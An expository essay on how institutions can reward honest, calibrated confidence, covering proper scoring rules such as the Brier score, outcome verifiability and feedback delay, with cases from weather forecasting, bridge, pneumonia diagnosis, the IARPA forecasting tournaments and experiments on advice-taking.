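# Outcome Verifiability and Feedback Delay in Institutions That Reward Calibration

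## What it takes to reward honest confidence

Weather services, banks, hospitals and governments employ people to say how likely things are. These people can fail by knowing too little or by sounding more or less sure than their knowledge warrants. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. When a well-calibrated adviser makes claims with 70% confidence, about 70% of them turn out to be true. Some institutions reward calibration by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Whether others could do the same depends largely on verifiability, the degree to which someone can establish an outcome in a way that all parties accept, and on feedback delay, the time between a forecast and its outcome becoming known.

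Suppose one adviser forecasts a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and another forecasts a 70% chance of war between two particular countries within the next thirty years. Their employer wants each to say 70% only if they believe it. The employer can easily reward the rain adviser with a bonus tomorrow evening whose size depends on the forecast and the weather. Rewarding the war adviser is harder. If no war comes, nobody can score the forecast for thirty years, by which time the adviser has probably retired. If fighting breaks out, the adviser and employer may disagree about whether it counts as a war.

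### Calibration and discrimination

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, in the long run, events occur as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, 30% of the events assigned a probability of 30% should occur. Calibration is therefore a property of a series of forecasts, not of a single one. A forecaster can achieve it just by stating the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't help a couple choose a day for an outdoor wedding. This forecaster lacks discrimination (sometimes called resolution), the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

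The Brier score takes in both. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Here are three invented forecasters on the same 100 days, 30 of them wet:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Wet days | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
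| States the base rate | 30% on all 100 days | 30 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Informed | 10% on 60 days, 60% on 40 days | 6 of 60, 24 of 40 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Knows everything, but timid | 40% on 70 days, 60% on 30 days | 0 of 70, 30 of 30 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The last three columns follow a standard formula set out in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023), which groups days by their forecast. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its actual frequency of rain. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency of rain and the overall base rate. Both averages are weighted by group size. The Brier score equals calibration error minus discrimination, plus a base-rate term (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 here) that no forecaster controls.

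The timid forecaster has by far the worst calibration of the three but still gets a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated one who recites the base rate. A good Brier score therefore doesn't prove good calibration, and Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, lists the belief that it does among the standard errors of clinical research. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, extends the point with an imaginary market analyst. Prices always rise when this analyst gives a 20% chance of a rise, and never when the analyst says 70%. An investor who trades against these forecasts could make a fortune. Yates concludes that the more fundamental skill is telling apart the occasions when an event will happen from those when it won't, and that calibration is a matter of attaching the right numbers. That seems right for anyone who has a track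 record of the analyst's stated confidence and the outcomes, and can use it to relabel the forecasts. A client who hears one forecast and has no track record can rely only on the stated probability.

The base-rate term makes scores hard to compare across different sets of questions. In another of Yates's examples, one diagnostician has a better score than a colleague (0.13 against 0.23), but only 10% of the first one's patients had the disease, against 45% of the colleague's. Subtracting the part of each score that comes from the base rate (0.09 and 0.2475) reverses the order. The first diagnostician did worse than someone who always forecast the base rate would have done, and the colleague did slightly better.

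### Why honesty gets the best expected score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. His remedy, now called the Brier score, gives a forecaster who believes an event has probability p no reason to report a probability q that differs from p.

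1. The expected loss from reporting q is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to q² − 2pq + p.
2. The expected loss from reporting the belief itself, q = p, is p − p².
3. Subtract the second from the first, and what remains is q² − 2pq + p² = (q − p)².

A square is never negative, and this one is zero only when q = p, so any report above or below the honest one makes the expected score worse. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reserve "strictly proper" for rules under which the honest report is the only best one, and the Brier score qualifies. The logarithmic score is also proper, but as Yates points out, a single forecast of 100% for something that fails to happen receives an infinite penalty. Few employers could enforce such a penalty.

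If an employer pays an adviser $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, an adviser who believes 70% expects $79 from reporting 70%, $78 from reporting 80%, and $70 from reporting 100%. The penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny, which matters as soon as anyone else rewards the adviser for sounding sure. If each percentage point of added confidence brings the adviser an extra 20 cents from clients, the most profitable report is 80%, because the exaggeration earns $2 and costs $1. Tying more money to the score would shrink the exaggeration but not eliminate it. The proof that honest reporting is optimal assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score.

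Adjusting the formula can also remove the incentive to report honestly. An employer can safely subtract the base-rate term, since no report can change it, but dividing is riskier. Many organisations publish "skill scores", which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery note that these are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, so the flaw matters most in short contests.

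Even a perfect incentive can only make forecasters honest. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes three qualities of a forecast: how well it matches the forecaster's own judgment, how well it matches events, and how much it benefits people who act on it. An adviser who knows nothing about the two countries and honestly reports a vague hunch achieves only the first.

### Rewards that put no price on overconfidence

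The most natural reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an adviser must say whether it will rain and how confident he or she is. An adviser who believes the chance of rain is 70% and answers "yes" expects a reward of 0.7 whatever confidence he or she reports, so overstating it carries no penalty. Admitting ignorance earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the adviser should always guess. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) identify the same defect in a common way of training language models and repair it by adding a Brier term to the reward.

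A payment rule that depends on the stated probability, q, can still reward exaggerated confidence. Suppose the employer pays q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't, so that more confidence in the correct outcome earns more pay. An adviser who believes the event is 70% likely expects 0.58 from saying 70% and 0.70 from saying 100%. Under this rule, anyone whose belief is above one half maximizes expected pay by claiming certainty.

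### The outcome that the proof takes for granted

Each of these formulas contains a 1 or a 0 for whether the event occurred, and somebody has to supply it. The proof that the formulas reward honesty assumes that the event either occurs or doesn't, that an observer can tell which, and that a payment follows. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a similar gold standard for judging a forecaster, which is to ask open questions, wait until they resolve, and then score the answers. The wait is a day for rain but may be thirty years for the war, and until then the employer has no grounds for paying an adviser who said 70% any differently from one who said 99%.

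Asking advisers how well they know their subject may not be a good substitute for checking outcomes. Yates has some evidence from 38 students and academics who gave probabilities for 20 college basketball games and rated their knowledge of the teams in each. They moved towards 50% when they felt ignorant, but the results of the games showed that their ratings had practically no relation to how well they scored (the average correlation was −0.007). Fifteen of the 38 did worse than if they had answered 50% to everything. These were amateurs, and Yates allows that professionals may be better at recognising when they know something.

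A single outcome is also limited evidence of a forecast's quality. If it stays dry after a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, the forecast may still have been good. Hoessly notes that a doctor sees whether a patient became ill, but never the probability that they would. The bonus still encourages honesty on a single forecast, because the adviser considers the expected bonus before the outcome is known. But to judge afterwards how good the adviser is, an employer needs many outcomes.

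### Four uses of outcomes

According to *Scoring Rules* (Winkler and Jose, 2010), scores are used both to evaluate probabilities against what happened and to give people a reason to state them carefully. In practice, outcomes have other uses too. Forecasters learn from them, employers use them to set pay and decide whom to keep or dismiss, and audiences who remember them use them to decide whether to believe the next forecast. A field's outcomes can be good enough for one of these uses and useless for another.

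**Learning** requires the fastest feedback. Larrick and Feiler argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience produces expertise only when feedback is immediate and accurate, and that feedback can be accurate only if the task is predictable. Kahneman and Klein reached much the same view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, although one started as a sceptic about experts and the other as an admirer. Even good feedback may not reduce confidence. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, the training school's statistics indicated that the assessments had negligible value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. Feedback may also improve one skill without improving another. In a training experiment that Yates reviews, people who received detailed results improved their calibration, but their discrimination stayed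 about the same.

Payment can reward honest confidence with very few outcomes, in principle just one, because the proof that it does so applies to each forecast separately. It can also work despite some delay, provided the adviser trusts the employer to pay and still cares about the money when it comes. But the outcome must be clear. If the result is disputed, there is nothing to put into the payment formula, and an adviser who expects a dispute will start forecasting how the dispute will end.

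**Keeping or dismissing people** based on their scores requires many forecasts, because luck dominates short records. In one of Hoessly's simulations, a forecaster who knew every true probability scored between 0.144 and 0.190 in 95% of runs of 300 outcomes. A forecaster with random errors of up to 20 percentage points scored between 0.156 and 0.203. Scoring both on the same questions would separate them faster, but small differences still take many questions to detect. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used 1,417 questions to detect differences of 0.004 in the Brier score between AI forecasters.

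Selection also changes what forecasters want, since a person who hopes to keep a job will say whatever makes a good impression. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, model an employer whose only reward is the job itself. If the employer could see the forecaster's raw information, its consistency would give some hint of quality even without a known outcome. But any forecaster who chooses what to report can feign consistency, so without a public outcome the employer cannot tell good forecasters from bad. When there is a public outcome, the best fixed rule is to ask for a single prediction at a well-chosen moment and hire the forecaster if it comes true. The moment should be early enough that the better forecaster still has an edge, because close to the event everybody knows the answer. This rule improves the odds of a good hire, which is a more modest aim than ranking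 forecasters precisely. Because the reward depends only on whether the prediction is right, the employer learns which result the forecaster thinks is more likely, but not how sure the forecaster is.

An audience rewards forecasters with a reputation for seeming competent, without using a fixed scoring formula. It will rarely compute an average over hundreds of forecasts. It needs outcomes that a lay person can recognise, soon enough to connect them with what the forecaster said. Without a proper scoring rule, there is also no proof that honesty is in the forecaster's interest. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) presents evidence that strategic incentives bias professional forecasters' survey answers, even though events eventually test their predictions.

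### The checks, in order

Anyone setting up a reward for calibration, or judging whether one can work, can put these questions in turn:

1. Does the field produce outcomes at all, and are they predictable enough for skill to show?
2. Do the people who hand out the reward see those outcomes?
3. Are there enough of them for the intended use?
4. Do they arrive while the reward can still affect what the forecaster says?
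5. Can the person who writes a question word it so that everyone accepts the answer?
6. If no outcome will ever come, what could stand in for it?

The rain adviser easily passes the first five questions. The war adviser has difficulty by the third, though a payment scheme might get past that question and fail on the fourth. The same questions apply to training AI models, where a program or a person marks each output and the mark serves as the outcome. They are easiest to answer for tasks with known answers and much harder for tasks whose success nobody can check during training.

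## Check whether the field supplies usable outcomes

The US National Weather Service has given the public numerical chances of rain nationwide since 1965. By the early 1970s no other profession seemed to be publishing probabilities as part of its routine work, so weather forecasters were an obvious group to study to find out whether experienced people could state their confidence accurately. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, and Robert Winkler, who taught at a business school, ran experiments with forecasters working ordinary shifts in five of the service's offices.

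### Temperature and rain in five weather offices

In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974), four Denver forecasters with an average of 26 years' experience predicted high and low temperatures 12 to 24 hours ahead. Two of them built their ranges in steps. Each first named a temperature that the actual one was equally likely to exceed or fall short of. He then split the range below it into two equally likely parts, split the lower part again, and made the corresponding splits above it. These five judgments produced one range that should contain the temperature half the time and a wider one that should contain it 75% of the time. Over 132 forecasts, the ranges contained it 45% and 73% of the time, and chance alone could easily explain gaps of that size.

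The ranges were narrow enough to be useful, averaging about 6 and 12 degrees Fahrenheit. Across all four forecasters, the middle estimates missed by just under 4 degrees on average, compared with about 9 for a forecast that simply gave the month's typical temperature.

The other two Denver forecasters did worse. They had to use ranges 5 and 9 degrees wide and say how likely each was to contain the temperature. On average they said 60% and 80%, but the ranges contained the temperature 46% and 66% of the time. They worked in the same office during the same season as the first two, so long experience evidently doesn't guarantee calibration on every kind of question. With only two people in each group, though, the difference may have come from the individuals rather than the format.

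For rain and snow, Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, collected forecasts from nine people at Great Falls, Montana, and six at Seattle. Each forecaster gave a chance of precipitation, looked at a computer-generated forecast, and then gave a final figure. These are the final figures from Great Falls, leaving out three values that the forecasters rarely used:

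| Stated chance | Number of forecasts | How often precipitation followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 398 | under 1% |
| 10% | 952 | 2% |
| 20% | 526 | 10% |
| 30% | 271 | 23% |
| 40% | 149 | 25% |
| 50% | 172 | 49% |
| 60% | 110 | 41% |
| 70% or 80% | 37 | 46% |

These weather forecasters overstated the chance of precipitation, despite the profession's reputation for near-perfect calibration. Over all 2,646 forecasts, the average stated chance was 20%, but precipitation followed only 12% of the time. At Seattle, the average forecast was 35% and the actual frequency was about 28%. The forecasters' discrimination was much better than their calibration, since precipitation was far more common after a forecast of 50% than after one of 10%. A reader with this table could correct most of the error by relabelling the forecasts. Why a forecaster might prefer to overstate the chance of rain depends on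 which mistakes the audience notices, which is a separate check.

In *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Winkler and Murphy (1975) checked 771 sets of rain forecasts against twenty rain gauges. Fourteen forecasters in St. Louis made the forecasts over one winter, giving the chance of rain at particular points and anywhere in the area. The point forecasts were quite reliable, but the area forecasts were considerably too low. On about 8% of occasions, a forecaster gave the whole area a lower chance of rain than a single point inside it, a logically impossible combination.

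Feedback might explain the contrast. The service normally measured rain at one official gauge, so forecasters routinely learned whether it had rained at that point, but not whether it had rained anywhere in the area. Confusion over definitions might also explain it. In a survey of almost 700 of the service's forecasters, only 40% preferred the official meaning of a "chance of rain" (the average chance at a point), while 36% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area.

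A second experiment counts against the feedback explanation. In the summer of 1974, nine forecasters in Rapid City, South Dakota, where the Black Hills make rain patchy, produced 222 sets of forecasts. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Experimental Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, found every type of forecast quite reliable, including those for the whole area. These forecasters probably had no more routine feedback about the whole area than their colleagues in St. Louis.

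In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler conclude from experimental and everyday forecasts that weather forecasters can state precipitation and temperature probabilities reliably. This conclusion is fair as long as it isn't taken to mean that forecasters always do so.

### What daily forecasting provides

A weather forecaster answers much the same question on every shift. One of the fourteen forecasters at St. Louis made 159 sets of forecasts in a single winter. Forecasters can check the outcome within a day or so by seeing whether a gauge holds at least a hundredth of an inch of water. The questions are also related, so what a forecaster learns from misjudging one cold front may help with the next.

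The Weather Service also regularly scored its forecasts. In *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary*, Cooley, Zbar and colleagues compared forecasts with results from April 1973 to March 1978 and reported gradual improvement in both temperature and precipitation forecasts. Better computer models could have produced that improvement even if forecasters learned nothing from their scores, but the service couldn't have known it was improving without the records.

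Knowing each outcome before making the next forecast also has a mathematical advantage. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that people who know all earlier outcomes whenever they make a forecast should always expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect good calibration on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent.

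Suppose an economist gives a 70% chance that output will shrink in each of ten industries next year, and all ten depend on whether a recession comes. If the results arrive together in December, nearly all ten will have shrunk or nearly none will, so the economist can't expect seven out of ten even if 70% was the right figure for every industry. If the results came in one at a time, the economist could adjust the later forecasts after seeing the first few, and the errors would tend to cancel. This is a theorem about what coherent forecasters should expect of themselves, so a forecaster with a bad theory of recessions may expect good calibration and not get it.

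An employer may learn much less from fifty forecasts resolved on the same day than from fifty resolved over a year. If one hidden cause drives all the same-day outcomes, those forecasts are closer to one test than to fifty.

### Bridge players and related questions

Expert bridge players, like weather forecasters, can state probabilities well. In this card game, two partners commit to winning a certain number of rounds, called tricks, and then try to do it. For a study published in 1987, the psychologist Gideon Keren waited until the bidding had fixed the target, then asked players how likely the partners were to succeed. Players learned the outcome within minutes. Experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident.

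Keren's explanation depends on how closely one question resembles the next. Most earlier experiments had used general-knowledge quizzes, where people tend to be overconfident. Learning that they were wrong about the length of a river doesn't help people judge their confidence about the date of a treaty. They might conclude that they are overconfident in general, but they can't tell on which questions. Similar bridge hands recur, so a player can learn that a certain distribution of cards fails more often than expected. On this view, an analyst will learn little from a hundred results on unrelated subjects.

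The comparison doesn't prove that feedback made the experts well calibrated. Players who judge odds well may be more likely to become experts, and Keren couldn't use random assignment to rule this out. Prompt feedback also isn't always enough. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted their own results before each session and learned their actual results afterwards. They knew how good they were relative to others and remembered their past results without bias, but they still predicted that they would do better than they did. A plausible explanation is that they were forecasting their own success, while Keren's players were judging a hand. If so, an institution should be wary of asking project managers for the odds on their own projects, however many past results they have seen.

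### Predictability and feedback are separate conditions

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs reliably related to what happens next, and the expert must have had an adequate chance to learn them. These conditions are easy to merge into one demand for "good feedback", as Larrick and Feiler nearly do.

Share prices show why feedback and predictability should be assessed separately. A stock-picker gets fast, exact and indisputable feedback, but public information gives almost no help in predicting how a particular share will perform, because the price already reflects that information. Firefighters can face the opposite problem. A burning building probably shows warning signs before it collapses, but Kahneman and Klein point out that a crew facing a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding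 has had no chance to learn them.

A lack of valid cues and a lack of feedback harm different qualities of a forecast. Without valid cues, nobody can discriminate, but forecasters can still be calibrated by stating the base rate. A stock-picker, for example, can say "50%" when asked whether each share will beat the median share. A reward for calibration can therefore work in an unpredictable field. The employer will mostly be paying people to admit ignorance, but that may be worth the money if they would otherwise make confident, baseless forecasts. Kahneman and Klein note that people in finance who succeed by luck are prone to an illusion of skill, and a long enough record of scored forecasts would expose it. Without feedback, forecasters may discriminate fairly well but still give the wrong probabilities, and they have no way of finding out.

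It is often hard to tell in advance whether a field is predictable. Kahneman and Klein admit that when the psychologist Philip Tetlock began his long study of political experts, nobody knew how it would turn out. Experts' failure to predict outcomes doesn't prove that a field is unpredictable, because a formula may pick up patterns too weak for people to notice or apply consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between statistical formulas and human judgment, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, about equally well in 65, and worse in 8.

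Anyone with old records can easily test whether a field is predictable by fitting a simple formula to some past cases and checking whether it beats the base rate on the rest. If it does, outcomes are at least partly predictable, and forecasters who can't beat the base rate are missing a usable pattern. If neither formulas nor people can beat it, the employer should treat the field as unpredictable for now.

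Both conditions apply to particular tasks rather than whole professions. Weather forecasters do better on rain and temperature than on hail. Auditors may be expert on unpaid invoices but much weaker on signs of fraud. Kahneman worries about people who carry confidence from one task to another. An intelligence analyst may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and then make long-term ones with the same confidence, even though feedback on those is late, rare and ambiguous.

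### Physicians and pneumonia

Doctors can be worse calibrated than weather forecasters, even though Kahneman and Klein count medicine among the fields with fairly reliable cues. In a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead, nine physicians estimated the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients who had come in with a cough, and chest X-rays showed who had it. Patients with higher estimates did have pneumonia more often, but the frequency rose very slowly. Among patients given the highest estimates, about 88%, fewer than 20% had it.

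The doctors' errors were much larger than the Great Falls forecasters' worst, most likely because an ordinary clinic gives doctors little usable feedback. A doctor who suspects pneumonia prescribes antibiotics, and the patient usually gets better whether or not the diagnosis was right. A doctor who doesn't suspect it sends the patient home without an X-ray and may never hear what happened. In both cases, nobody compares the doctor's estimate with the result.

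The doctors may also have reported high probabilities out of caution, because missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Nobody was paying these nine to keep that worry out of their estimates. We can't tell from the calibration figures how much of the gap came from mistaken belief and how much from caution. The difference matters when designing a reward, because a proper scoring rule gives a cautious doctor a reason to report the lower probability he or she believes, but a mistaken doctor needs feedback to learn what the right probability is.

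The pneumonia study shows that practitioners' judgments can be far out of line with results even when a field has predictable outcomes and a good instrument for measuring them. It doesn't show that doctors are badly calibrated in general, because it covered one diagnosis in a setting where most coughs turn out to be something else. Kahneman and Klein also discuss an older list that sorts professions by whether their members show real expertise, and physicians appear on both sides of it.

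### Making outcomes where few existed

A clinic could correct this by writing down each estimate and following up with the patients. Political forecasting needed a bigger change, because its outcomes were often distant or vague.

In his early research, Tetlock asked experts to forecast political and economic events, often years ahead. The experts were overconfident, and Kahneman and Klein report that on long-term forecasts the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large-scale history is too complex for long-term forecasting, which they call "simply impossible".

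Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran forecasting tournaments on the same broad subject. The organisers asked whether a specific event would happen by a specific date, usually within months, instead of asking where a country was heading. They also chose events that people judged between 10% and 90% likely, because an event that everybody expects does little to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

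The gains were substantial, but their size depends on which forecasts are compared. Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project, the most successful of the competing research teams. A study of four years of its results by Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over those of untrained volunteers. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the project's best combined forecasts beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

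The larger figures are for the whole system, not a typical member. The project trained volunteers, put some of them in teams, gave more weight to those with good records, and pushed the pooled forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Each year it also picked out the most accurate 2% or so, whom it called superforecasters, and had them work together. According to Tetlock and Gardner, about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next. They would have dropped back towards the average if their success had been mostly luck.

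The tournament's scores aren't directly comparable with those from Tetlock's earlier work because the questions were different. The comparisons with untrained volunteers and with the control group are fair because all the participants answered the same questions.

The tournaments showed that part of a field with a terrible reputation was predictable, and that a reward could work there once somebody wrote questions with early, clear answers. That doesn't refute Kahneman and Klein on long-term forecasting. Questions that must resolve within months can't cover what a country will look like in twenty years, and a 10% floor on probability excludes the rare events that governments may fear most. A designer who copies the tournaments should first check that the remaining questions still matter to the people paying for the answers.

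### Outcomes that the advice hides

A weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but much other advice determines whether there will be an outcome to check it against. If a company drops a project because its adviser expects failure, nobody learns how the project would have gone. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid a loan.

*Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, by the economists Odilon Camara and Nicolas Dupuis, models an adviser who wants to seem competent and an audience that sees the outcome only if it acts. The adviser can then protect their reputation by recommending against a project whose outcome might make them look incompetent.

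A proper scoring rule doesn't automatically remove the temptation. Suppose a company funds a project only if the adviser gives it at least a 50% chance of success. For each funded project, the company pays the adviser $100 minus $100 times the Brier score. It must also decide what to pay for a rejected one.

- If it pays $90, an adviser who believes a project has a 60% chance expects only $76 from saying so. Saying 40% kills the project and earns $90.
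- If it pays nothing, an adviser who believes the chance is 10% does better by saying 50%. The project goes ahead, and a forecast of 50% earns $75 whatever happens.
- If it pays exactly $75, neither lie is profitable. Honest advisers who favour a project always expect at least $75, and those who oppose it can't expect more than $75 by pretending otherwise.

The $75 fee is the same whether the adviser says 1% or 49%, so the company still has no reason to trust the exact number on any project it rejects.

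Payments that keep advisers honest are harder to set when an investor backs long shots. Suppose the investor funds anything with at least a 20% chance. An adviser who knows a project is hopeless can say 20%, watch it fail, and collect $96. An adviser who believes a project has a 50% chance, and says so, expects $75. A flat fee for rejections can't keep both honest, because it would have to be at least $96 to stop the first from overstating the chance and at most $75 to stop the second from rejecting the project. The investor can solve this by paying $96 for each rejection and adding a $60 bonus whenever a funded project succeeds. The amounts will need to be different if the adviser also wants a reputation or would enjoy working on the project.

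Payment can induce an adviser to say honestly whether a project meets the threshold for approval, but checking whether the adviser was right requires an outcome, which a rejected project doesn't produce. The direct remedy is to go ahead with a few rejected cases chosen at random. A bank can afford to do this with small loans. The equivalent test in a hospital would mean withholding treatment that it believes a patient needs, which it can't do, and a government won't ignore a random selection of its attack warnings.

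Advice can also create the outcome that seems to confirm it. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. An accuracy bonus based on a simple count of correct predictions would have rewarded him.

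Warnings are often hard to score because they can change the outcome. If a government acts on a forecast of war and the war doesn't happen, the forecast looks wrong even if acting on it prevented the war. A partial solution is to ask for two forecasts, one assuming the government acts and one assuming it doesn't, and to score only the one whose condition is met. The other can never be scored, even though the decision often depended on it.

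### Five questions to ask of any field

The answers below are for typical cases. A particular clinic or ministry may do better or worse.

| Question | Rain tomorrow | Pneumonia in a patient with a cough | A political event within a year | A global disaster later this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do similar questions keep coming up? | Yes, every day | Yes, in a busy clinic | To some extent | Hardly ever |
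| Can anyone beat the base rate? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the IARPA tournaments showed | Nobody knows |
| Does the answer arrive in time to improve later forecasts? | Yes, within a day or so | Only if the clinic follows up its patients | Often, after weeks or months | No |
| Does an agreed instrument or procedure settle it? | Yes, a rain gauge | Usually, an X-ray | Only if the question names one | Perhaps, if the disaster happens |
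| Will the outcome appear whatever the adviser says? | Yes | No, because the doctor's opinion affects who gets an X-ray | Usually, but a warning may change events | No, because a warning may lead to prevention |

A "no" in the second row makes the forecasts less valuable but doesn't rule out rewarding honesty. A "no" in the third or fifth row is more serious, because there is then nothing to base the reward on. The clinic can change both of its weak answers at modest cost by X-raying a random sample of the patients its doctors would have sent home. An institution can't do anything similar for a disaster decades away, so if it wants honest confidence estimates, it has to score earlier events that bear on the disaster or find a substitute for the outcome.

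## Check what the people who reward advice can see

A field can produce prompt, clear outcomes and still fail to reward honest confidence, because the people who hire advisers or act on their advice may never see the results. A patient rarely learns how often a surgeon's predictions come true, and few viewers remember what a television pundit said before the last election. Patients and viewers have to judge the adviser on something else, and the easiest thing to judge is usually how sure the adviser sounds. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. It works well enough when people who know more are also surer, but it gives anyone who wants influence a reason to sound sure.

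### Advice with and without feedback

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, studied when people stop relying on an adviser's confidence and start relying on results. In the second of two experiments, 377 people, mostly students, saw photographs of strangers' heads and shoulders and estimated each stranger's weight by dividing 100% probability among fourteen ten-pound bands. An adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length picture then named one band and stated a confidence, such as 65%, and the participants could revise their estimates. A proper scoring rule determined how many lottery tickets they earned, which gave them a reason to use the advice well.

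The researchers invented the advisers, and each participant dealt with just one over five photographs. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure on average, and modest ones about 30% sure. Confidence was no guide to accuracy, because some advisers of each sort always named the right band and the others always missed by two to four bands.

The researchers measured influence by how far participants moved towards the advice, from 0 for not moving to 1 for adopting it completely. One group was told after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, a second was not told, and a third could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph.

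| Feedback on the adviser | Influence of confident and modest advisers | Influence of accurate and inaccurate advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 and 0.63 (possibly chance) | 0.82 and 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 and 0.60 | 0.77 and 0.79 (possibly chance) |
| One lottery ticket | 0.77 and 0.54 | No clear difference |

When feedback was free, advisers' influence depended on how accurate they were. Without feedback, confident advisers influenced people about 50% more than modest ones, whether or not they were right.

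The participants who had to pay for feedback are probably closest to real clients, who can usually find out how an adviser has done if they take the trouble. They bought feedback only about 22% of the time, and they were less likely to check confident advisers, who most needed checking. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with a modest one. Participants who never bought any moved 0.83 of the way towards confident advisers and 0.42 towards modest ones, while confidence made no difference among those who did buy. Part of that contrast may reflect differences between people who choose to check and people who don't. The price was also steep, since nobody could earn more than two tickets from a photograph.

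An employer should have someone compile every adviser's track record and show it to clients without waiting for them to ask. If clients have to ask, an adviser's confident manner can discourage them from checking.

Even with free feedback, participants didn't reward calibration exactly. They rated their advisers' credibility on a five-point scale, and inaccurate advisers got 2.39 if they had been confident and 2.98 if they had been modest. Accurate advisers got 4.41 and 4.27, a difference that could be due to chance. Overconfidence therefore lowered an adviser's rating, but an adviser who was always right and claimed to be only 30% sure was rated almost as highly as a confident one. The penalty for overconfidence appeared only in the ratings, since participants followed a wrong adviser who had been 95% sure no less than one who had been 30% sure.

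### Exaggerations too small to notice

It's easy to catch an adviser who is 95% sure and wrong five times in a row, but most exaggeration is milder, and people can miss it even when they see every outcome. Sah and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by the psychologists Price and Stone, in which participants saw two advisers forecast whether shares would rise or fall. Both advisers always predicted the same direction, but one added 15 percentage points of confidence, saying 80% where the other said 65%. Participants saw the results of 24 forecasts and still preferred the overconfident adviser.

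One possible explanation is that they compared the advisers one forecast at a time. Suppose an honest adviser gives each of 100 shares a 65% chance of rising, and 65 of them rise. A rival gives each share an 80% chance. The rival's forecast is closer to the outcome for the 65 shares that rise and further from it for the other 35, so a client who counts wins will prefer the rival. The Brier score, where lower is better, favours the honest adviser by 0.2275 to 0.25 because it penalises the rival much more for the shares that don't rise. People who reward advice therefore need to see scores averaged over many forecasts, because a list of hits and misses can lead them to reward exaggeration.

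Competition can make this worse. In Radzevick and Moore (2011), *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, advisers tried to sell their advice to customers, and overconfidence helped them do it. They were overconfident even when each was paired with a single customer, and more so when they competed with other sellers. Competition had the same effect in a further experiment where some advisers were better than others. An organisation that invites several consultants to pitch for a contract may therefore get more exaggerated claims than one that talks to a single firm, unless it compares their records as well as their pitches.

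### Outcomes that everyone could see

Viewers of a weather forecast find out within hours whether it rained. Yet Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, found a large bias at a commercial broadcaster that reached more than 87 million American households. They compared its forecasts for 42 places with 14 months of rainfall records. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain later the same day almost 5,000 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions. The problem was mostly with low-probability forecasts, since those from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

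Viewers' reactions could explain this. People who get soaked after hearing "5%" will blame the forecaster, but they will probably forget a day when they carried an umbrella for nothing. A broadcaster that wants to keep its audience then has a reason to overstate small chances of rain.

Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with one of the channel's meteorologists, suggest a more mundane cause. The forecasters edited a verbal description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of entering probabilities directly. Software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. The software seems to have treated every chance below 30% as roughly the same "dry" forecast.

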